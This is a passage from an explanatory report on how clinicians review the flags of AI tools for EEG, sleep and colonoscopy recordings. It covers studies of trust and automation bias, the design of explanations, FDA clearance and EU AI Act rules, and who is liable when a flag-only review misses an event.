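| Kappa for the whole night, checking every epoch | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Kappa for the whole night, checking gray areas only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Kappa within gray areas, checking every epoch | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
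| Kappa within gray areas, checking gray areas only | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The headline saving of "up to 65 min" was for the least experienced technologist. The paper reports savings of 16 and 4 minutes for the two experienced technologists, but these figures compare one technologist using the platform with the other not using it. Compared with their own times without the platform, technologist 1 saved about 9 minutes and technologist 2 about 11. These are still rough estimates, because the technologists timed themselves and each scored different recordings with and without the platform.

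The gain in agreement of "as much as 0.17 κ" applies only within the gray areas, for technologists 2 and 3. Given the stage proportions above, a gain of 0.17 would mean agreeing on about 12 more epochs in every 100. Over the whole night, agreement rose by 0.13 κ for technologist 2, stayed level for technologist 1 and fell by 0.04 for technologist 3.

Technologist 3 agreed more with the other scorers on the epochs they checked, but slightly less overall. This may be because some of the labels they left unchecked were wrong. The researchers suggest instead that this technologist may have had harder recordings. Ten recordings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

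### What the technologists said about trust

In 30-minute interviews, all three technologists said the platform was easy to fit into their work but wanted more accurate staging. Technologist 1 had expected it to save time but concluded that "the algorithm is not good enough". Technologist 2 thought the algorithm might already match the agreement between human scorers.

Technologist 2 worried that the suggestions might shift their choice of stage, and technologist 3 suspected an "unconscious bias" towards the suggested stage. Neither could know how often the suggestions influenced them, and the researchers don't report how many suggestions each technologist changed.

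The study also shows why trust and reliance should be measured separately. Technologist 1 criticised the algorithm but did not check its labels outside the gray areas, because the instructions were to check only those areas. Their agreement with the ten scorers barely changed.

According to the abstract, the study quantified trust, but the evidence on trust comes only from these interviews. The team had also built the platform, so the technologists may have been more polite about it. Interviews with three people can show what kinds of concern arise, but not how common each is.

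The researchers add that overall accuracy may not earn a technologist's trust. Two algorithms could differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but that difference could include a signal pattern that an expert considers essential to a sleep stage. A technologist who sees the software miss an obvious pattern may reasonably doubt its other labels.

### Endoscopists who delegate detection

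Technologists in the platform study had to follow a protocol, but clinicians in ordinary practice can often decide how much to use a tool. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. All 13 had used software that marks possible polyps on live colonoscopy video. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and followed a trial of the software in routine practice.

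Barkun and colleagues treat trust as deciding how much of the detection work an endoscopist delegates to the software. They identify three kinds of trust:

- performance trust, the belief that the software finds polyps that matter
- process trust, the belief that it fits into the workflow
- prospective trust, the expectation that later versions will be better.

They also describe three levels of delegation. With primary delegation, the endoscopist treats an alert as the first evidence of a polyp and responds at once. With supervisory delegation, the endoscopist searches independently and uses the software as a backup. With minimal delegation, the endoscopist ignores the software or turns it off. None of the endoscopists relied on the software alone.

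Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, even for tiny polyps that may not matter, and felt less afraid of missing something. Mid-career endoscopists mostly used the software as a safety net and learned to ignore false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it because they found the alerts distracting and saw little benefit. Several tried it again every few months and were still dissatisfied.

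False alarms reduced trust mainly through their effect on the workflow. The endoscopists said false alarms took mental effort and sometimes led them to switch the software off. Barkun and colleagues cite a study that counted 26 to 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief.

Barkun and colleagues conjecture that these patterns explain why polyp-detection software has raised detection in randomised trials but given mixed results in everyday practice. They suggest that a trial protocol keeps endoscopists engaged with the software, whereas in practice each one decides how much to delegate. They interviewed a small, deliberately chosen group and did not compare each person's delegation with the number of polyps they found.

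A late-career endoscopist who turns the software off may be right to do so. If they miss few polyps, they have little to gain from the alerts but still have to put up with them. Finding out whether their distrust is misplaced would require measuring how many polyps the same endoscopists miss with and without the software.

False flags should distract someone reading a stored recording less than they distract an endoscopist watching live video, although they still take time. The endoscopist has to judge an alert while steering the instrument, and can't easily return to a stretch of bowel after the examination. Someone reading an overnight EEG can pause, change the display and leave doubtful flags until the end.

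The way stored recordings are read also limits how freely a reviewer can choose how much to rely on the tool. Using the tool as a second check resembles supervisory delegation. Flag-only review delegates the whole search to the tool, so a reviewer who distrusts it can only reject more flags or go back to reading the full recording.

### Confidence values and reasons

A flag can come with information that helps the reviewer decide whether to believe it. The simplest is a confidence value, which technologist 3 asked for in the interviews. It can help only if it means what the reviewer thinks it means. In the earlier calibration example, showing "61%" beside a flag whose true probability was about 2% would mislead the reviewer.

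Showing correct probabilities could cause a different problem when a tool's threshold is set for high recall. With a threshold of 0.02, many flags would carry values such as 3% or 5%, and a reviewer may reject these without looking closely. Sorting flags into broad bands, or showing the value only after the reviewer has made a first judgement, might reduce this risk. No study described here has tested either approach on long recordings.

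The tool can also give a reason for the flag, for example by highlighting the electrodes or the part of the waveform that contributed most to the score. Many programs calculate these highlights after the model has made its prediction. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods only approximate the model's reasoning, and that two methods can explain the same prediction differently. A reviewer may therefore be convinced by a reason that had little to do with the flag.

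### Similar past cases

Barnett and colleagues built ProtoPMed-EEG, a model that uses examples to explain its predictions. It sorts 50-second EEG samples from intensive care into six classes: seizure, four rhythmic or periodic patterns that can resemble seizures, and everything else. The model compares each sample with 45 real EEG samples called prototypes, of which 30 represent one class each and 15 represent a mixture of two. To score a class, it multiplies the sample's similarity to each prototype by a weight that links that prototype to the class, then adds the results. The examples on the screen are therefore ones the model used to calculate its prediction.

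Eight medical professionals tested it, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with AI help and once without. The researchers randomly chose whether each user had help in the first or second session. The help consisted of the most similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities.

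Average accuracy in classifying EEG patterns rose from 47% to 71% with the AI display. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, a 2022 preprint by Barnett, Guo and colleagues, reports individual gains of 11 to 39 percentage points. Users took longer with the AI, about 32 seconds per sample compared with 25.

Some of the gain may come from practice. Of the eight who finished, the five who had the AI in their second session gained 27 points on average, while the three who had it first gained 20. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average gain of about 23 points, so session order explains little of the gain.

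The preprint doesn't report how often users followed the model when it was wrong. A net gain of 24 points could mean that users corrected 24 answers in every 100 and made no new errors, or that they corrected 34 and changed ten right answers to wrong ones. Telling which happened requires each user's answers on the samples that the model misclassified.

The study also had no group that saw the probabilities without the examples, so users might have gained as much from the bar chart alone. One user commented, "It is useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. The researchers chose samples on which experts largely agreed and included equal numbers from each class, so the test was easier than real monitoring, where most of the signal is ordinary background.

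All seven users who answered a survey felt their ability had improved after the session with AI, compared with three after the session without it. Nobody had told them their scores, so these answers measure confidence rather than skill.

*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the brief discharges that overnight EEG tools are designed to detect. For each one-second EEG, the model finds the ten most similar ones in its training data and averages the expert votes on them. If an average of 70% of the experts voted for a discharge across those ten, the score is 0.7. A reviewer can check this score by looking at the examples and their votes, which is easier than interpreting an unexplained probability.

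Tang and colleagues asked five neurologists to rank possible matches for 100 EEGs without telling them which method had chosen each match. The neurologists put the match from Tang's model first 47% of the time, compared with 37% for the next best method and 10% for a random EEG with the same label. All 100 EEGs contained clear discharges, so the test didn't cover the matches reviewers would see for a false flag. A reviewer deciding whether to reject a flag needs to know whether a burst of muscle activity would also bring up ten convincing discharges. Tang and colleagues also did not test whether seeing the matches changed anyone's decisions.

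Examples could also cover longer stretches of a recording. *Between patterns and predictions* describes a research prototype that finds patients whose EEG developed similarly and helps clinicians locate segments worth inspecting. The developers say that before any clinical use they would have to check prospectively whether clinicians agree that the matched patients are similar.

### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

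Jabbour and colleagues review experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors and find mixed results, including evidence that explanations can lead people to trust flawed AI. In theory, explanations should help, because a poor one gives reviewers a reason to reject a wrong prediction.

A recent test of medical students supports the pessimistic view. In EndoAI (2026), students diagnosed 21% of cases correctly with no explanation, 23% with a correct AI-generated explanation and 9% with a misleading one. Their confidence was about 1.9 on a three-point scale with either kind of explanation and 1.4 without one, even though correct explanations barely improved accuracy and misleading ones more than halved it.

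These were written explanations for students on a task they found very hard, so the size of the effect may not carry over to specialists looking at a waveform, who may be better at judging whether an explanation makes sense. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes research in which non-experts deferred to a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians more often noticed the mistakes.

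An explanation can also make an error easier to see. A prototype that looks nothing like the flagged EEG should make a reviewer suspicious, while a highlighted electrode on its own gives them little basis for disagreeing. To test this, researchers could show the same flags to three groups of reviewers, giving one group no explanation, one a probability, and one similar cases. Each group would need to see enough false flags to measure how often it accepted them. ProtoPMed-EEG's developers could run much of this comparison with their existing samples.

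### Visible false flags and unseen misses

Hiding unreliable predictions is another way to prevent over-reliance, but the reviewer then has to work out what a missing prediction means. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 259 physicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the physicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were contributing. They first assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw every prediction, including some chosen from a kind the model nearly always got wrong. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions.

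On the conditions where the AI was unreliable, physicians were 66% accurate without it, 56% when they saw its predictions and 64% when it instead showed a message deferring to them. Hiding the predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy. But physicians who saw the message missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI. They seem to have taken the message as a weak sign that the condition was absent, although it did not mean that.

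The lack of a flag suggests that nothing is there, so reviewers should search unflagged stretches of a recording less hard than flagged ones. But they may come to trust the lack of a flag more than the tool's recall justifies, and their everyday experience gives them little chance to correct this.

In the invented night from the section on thresholds, the tool's lenient setting caught 11 of 12 event epochs and raised 95 false flags. After 20 such nights of flag-only review, the reviewer has seen 220 true flags and 1,900 false ones, but none of the 20 event epochs the tool missed. To the reviewer, about nine in ten flags are false, yet the tool appears never to miss an event.

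Reviewers may therefore come to distrust the flags of a tool tuned for high recall, yet rely too much on it when it flags nothing. This is an inference, because no study described here followed the same reviewers over months and measured the two kinds of trust separately.

The evidence for the first half is fairly good. The endoscopists said that false alarms reduced their trust, and nurses responded more slowly after needless alarms from the same patient. But the mid-career endoscopists learned to ignore false alarms and kept using the software, so distrust isn't inevitable. The best evidence for the second half is the physicians' response to the deferral message. German radiologists who could see a "normal" tag had lower detection, which is weaker evidence for the same point.

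If the inference is right, reviewers' trust is a poor guide to setting the threshold. Reviewers would probably like the same tool much better at the strict setting, where half of its flags are correct but it misses three of the 12 event epochs instead of one. If a clinic raised the threshold in response to complaints, trust would improve but recall would fall.

The effect should be weaker when reviewers read the whole recording with the tool's marks, because they sometimes find an event that the tool didn't mark. Reviewers who see only the flagged parts can't find these events themselves, so the clinic has to tell them about the misses. It could audit unflagged epochs and show reviewers the missed events it finds, together with an estimate of how many more there are.

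The clinic could also test the inference by asking reviewers each month to estimate how many of 100 flags are correct and how many of 100 events the tool flags. It could compare the first estimate with the log of accepted flags and the second with the audit. If reviewers trust the tool too much when it flags nothing, their second estimate should rise towards 100 during flag-only review, then fall once they start to see the misses.

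## Legal duties of human review and responsibility for a missed event

Regulators treat the reviewer as a safeguard against a flagging tool's errors. In the United States, the FDA expects a qualified person to verify what the software marks. In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of many medical AI systems. Neither specifies how much of a recording the reviewer must read.

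### Why a flagging tool is a medical device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that supports clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exemption, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that records signals.
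2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A flagging tool fails the first condition for the exemption, however carefully a person checks its output. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, and lists software that analyses breathing patterns from a sleep apnoea monitor as an example of a device. Software is a device even if it examines five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart recorder and only recommends follow-up testing. But software that lists treatments for a patient whose report already gives a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can qualify for the exemption,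 because it uses the reported diagnosis and does not analyse the signal.

The 2026 text adds that occasional measurements, such as routine vital signs, don't usually form a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this as more a clarification of the 2022 version than a real change. This addition doesn't affect overnight recordings, because they are continuous.

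The FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, under the fourth condition. It considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when users have too little time to weigh other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore can't meet this condition.

FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that makers describe their training data and validation results, and alert users to missing or corrupted inputs. This advice is for software that could qualify for the exemption. Flagging tools fail the first condition, so the guidance doesn't cover how their makers should deal with automation bias. Those makers have to satisfy FDA's device rules instead.

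### What one clearance shows

The FDA puts programs that mark spikes and seizures in long EEGs in class II, its middle risk category. The FDA's *Automatic event detection software for full-montage electroencephalograph* defines this type of program and makes "all output subject to verification by qualified user". An unmarked seizure produces no output to verify, so a reviewer could fully meet this requirement and still miss the seizure.

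FDA (2025) cleared new seizure-detection software from Ceribell, the maker of Clarity, for patients aged one and over. The software marks sections of recorded EEG that may contain seizures, to assist qualified practitioners. It also notifies them when seizures take up at least 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. According to the clearance summary, the software gives no diagnosis, and its notifications can't replace real-time expert monitoring of the EEG.

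Ceribell tested the algorithm on recordings from 1,701 patients in acute-care hospitals. Expert neurologists reviewed the recordings without seeing the software's output, and a seizure counted when two-thirds of the panel agreed.

| Share of time in seizure | Episodes | Recall (95% confidence interval) | False detections per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 346 | 93.9% (90.0 to 96.5) | 0.18 |
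| At least 50% | 143 | 96.5% (92.1 to 98.8) | 0.08 |
| At least 90% | 68 | 94.1% (85.5 to 98.5) | 0.04 |

The software missed about 21 of the 346 episodes in the first row, including ten of the 77 episodes in patients aged 12 to 17. It raised about four false detections per day. The pass criteria required the lower end of the confidence interval for recall to be at least 70%, and the upper end for false detections to be at most 0.446 per hour, or about 11 per day. The software did much better than this, but a considerably weaker tool would also have passed.

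The test may provide little evidence about short, isolated seizures. If it used the same five-minute stretches as Clarity, a 20-second seizure would fill only about 7% of a stretch, which is below the lowest level tested. In an overnight EEG, a single short seizure may be the most important finding.

The summary also describes usability testing, but its accuracy figures are for the algorithm alone. It reports no study of how many seizures practitioners found when they worked from the marks. FDA's clearance therefore depends on human review for safety, although the published evidence doesn't measure how well that review works.

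FDA also approved in advance a plan that lets Ceribell update the algorithm by optimising it and adding training data, without applying for a new clearance each time. Ceribell must test each update on independent data against the established acceptance criteria and notify customers. If those are the criteria described above, an update could lower recall by several points and still pass. A hospital that has audited one version would need to repeat the audit after an update.

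Other EEG clearances give the reviewer a similar role. Users of Persyst 15, cleared in October 2025, must "exercise professional judgment in using the information", according to Innolitics' *Persyst 15 EEG Review and Analysis Software*. Innolitics gives almost the same wording for Epitel's REMI-AI, a seizure detector cleared a year earlier.

### European rules and the delayed AI Act

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products against EU law, must examine this software before its maker can sell it. Medical AI that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

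Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Awareness of the bias may not be enough, because the technologists who suspected that the sleep platform influenced them couldn't know how often it did.

The duties for high-risk medical devices will not apply until 2 August 2028. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

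The amendment may also reduce Article 14's requirements for medical devices. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission can limit an AI Act requirement where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements and systems this covers. Until it does, makers of flagging tools can't be sure that Article 14 will apply to them in full.

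Older tools may avoid these duties. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the Act doesn't cover high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless their makers significantly modify them. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Soares wrote this before the amendment was finally adopted. If the rule still stands, a private clinic could keep using a tool bought in 2027 that never has to meet Article 14.

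One AI Act duty already applies to hospitals that use these tools. Since February 2025, they have had to address their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of understanding to taking measures to support it. One such measure would be showing reviewers the events that an audit found in the unflagged parts of recordings.

### A draft for an expert to sign

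Developers often describe their systems much as the regulators do. *GROND* (Jing, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for two kinds of EEG pattern common in critically ill patients, repeated discharges and rhythmic slow waves. For each ten-second segment, the system works out which side of the brain is involved, where the pattern is and how fast it repeats, then drafts a description in the standard terms of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society. Jing and colleagues call the output "a starting point for expert sign-off" and want the reviewer to accept, edit or reject each field.

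Four experts scored 200 segments of each of four pattern types. The system's agreement with the experts was not significantly worse than their agreement with one another for any attribute tested. For the frequency of discharges on one side of the brain, it was slightly better, with a reliability coefficient of 0.93 compared with 0.90 between experts.

Those comparisons included only segments that most of the four experts accepted as real examples of the pattern. For rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, this left 104 of 200 segments. A draft might therefore give an accurate frequency for a pattern that many experts would say isn't there. The reviewer has to judge whether the pattern exists before correcting the details, and a finished sentence could make it easy to skip that step.

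The drafts also don't show when confidence is low, so a doubtful case looks as certain as a clear one. Jing and colleagues recommend that experts visually check ambiguous segments and any frequency near 2.5 per second, which is close to the border between seizure and non-seizure patterns. They expect to add confidence estimates later.

Jing and colleagues compared the system with experts working on prepared segments, but did not test what happens when an expert signs its drafts. In a later check, one of the paper's authors reviewed the cases where the system and the original label differed by more than 0.5 discharges per second, and judged the system right in 94%. The original labels may well have been wrong, but if the reviewer could see which answer came from the system, anchoring could explain part of the 94%.

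### Does required review make a tool safe?

In the comparison of three EEG programs, specialists overruled Persyst on almost every recording it had wrongly flagged, but also on nearly a quarter of those it had correctly flagged. The requirement for review protects patients from a wrong diagnosis of epilepsy much better than from a missed one.

When reviewers check only what the tool flags, they can't catch the events it missed, such as the 21 episodes in Ceribell's test. A maker can't claim both the safety of full review and the speed of flag-only review for the same use of its product.

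Incident reports are unlikely to reveal missed events, because staff can't report an event that nobody saw. FDA's page for EEG event-detection software lists 33 adverse-event reports from 2022 to 2025. The most common problems were cracks, unintended movement and breakage, and only three of the 39 problems listed concerned software. The page shows no category for missed events, though software that misses about 6% of seizure episodes in a validation test must also miss some in hospitals.

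### What a signature covers

Long before AI, doctors signed reports on recordings they had not read in full. In the workflow Cleveland Clinic describes, the physician who signs the report on a day-long EEG relies partly on the technologist's reading. With flag-only review, the physician relies on a model's threshold instead, and nobody can explain what was in the rest of the recording because nobody has read it.

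If the reviewer confirms a seizure in a flagged stretch, the recording contains a seizure whatever the unread part shows. But a report of no seizures is correct only if the tool missed none.

The chance that a signed negative report is wrong also depends on how common positive recordings are among the patients. In the ambulatory EEG test, where 42% of recordings were positive, about 5% of the negative conclusions were wrong. If 10% of recordings were positive and recall stayed the same, about 0.8% would be wrong. A clinic that reads mostly recordings from people with known epilepsy should therefore be more careful about signing a negative report based on flags alone.

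When a report counts events, any that the tool or the reviewer misses make the count too low. For example, a sleep report based only on flagged breathing pauses would then underestimate the number per hour, which could place a patient in a milder category of apnoea even though every pause in the report was real.

The AASM's 2017 position statement on home sleep apnoea tests requires a physician who is board-certified in sleep medicine, or supervised by someone who is, to review and interpret the raw data, so the physician cannot sign from a summary alone. It is less clear whether "raw data" means the whole night's recording or only the stretches the software selected.

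A report could state which parts of the recording the signer read. For the invented night at the lenient threshold, it might include this statement: "The reviewer read 106 flagged epochs out of 960. No one read the rest. In this clinic's audit, the tool flagged 92% of event epochs." The referring doctor could then decide whether a negative result is enough or the patient's symptoms justify a full reading.

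### Who answers for an event in the unread part?

Courts will decide who is responsible for a missed event by applying national law to the facts of each case, but the tool's documents support several positions. The argument for holding the reviewer responsible is that FDA's definition requires a qualified user to verify the output, and the reviewer signed the report. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer dismissed a correct flag or had a reason to look further, such as a nurse's note of a convulsion at 3 a.m. It is much weaker when the event was in an unflagged stretch and the hospital had told the reviewer to read only the flags, because verifying every flag would not have revealed the event.

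The hospital is arguably responsible for a missed event because it chose to have staff review only the flagged parts of the recording, decides whether to audit the rest and, where the tool allows it, sets the threshold. A hospital that relied on Ceribell's notifications instead of expert monitoring would be acting against the terms of the clearance, and the maker could use this in its defence.

The hospital could reply that its old method missed more. In the multi-day ECG study, for example, the AI missed far fewer critical arrhythmias than the technicians. But the patients whose arrhythmias it missed could point out that nobody had looked at that part of their recording. If the law treated every such miss as negligence, hospitals would have a reason to keep the less accurate method. Compensating those patients without requiring them to prove fault would avoid this, though somebody would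 have to fund it.

The maker trained the model, decided which accuracy figures to publish and controls the updates. The maker's responsibility is clearest if the tool performed worse than the published figures on the kind of recording it was cleared for, or if an update lowered recall without warning. The maker could answer that it disclosed a recall of about 94%, so hospitals knew the tool would miss some events. That defence is weaker if the maker's advertising promised time savings that are possible only when nobody reads the unflagged part.

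Responsibility for a missed event should fall mostly on whoever decided that nobody would read that part of the recording. When reviewers read only the flagged parts, that is usually the hospital. The maker should bear more of the responsibility if the hospital cannot change the threshold, or if the maker withholds the accuracy figures the hospital needs to judge the risk. A reviewer should not be solely responsible unless they were free to read the unflagged parts and had a reason to.

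To apply this after a missed seizure, investigators would need to know which software version and threshold the hospital used, which parts of the recording the tool flagged, and which parts the reviewer opened. AI-HEART already logs who changed what in a report. A log of the parts nobody opened would be just as useful in a dispute.
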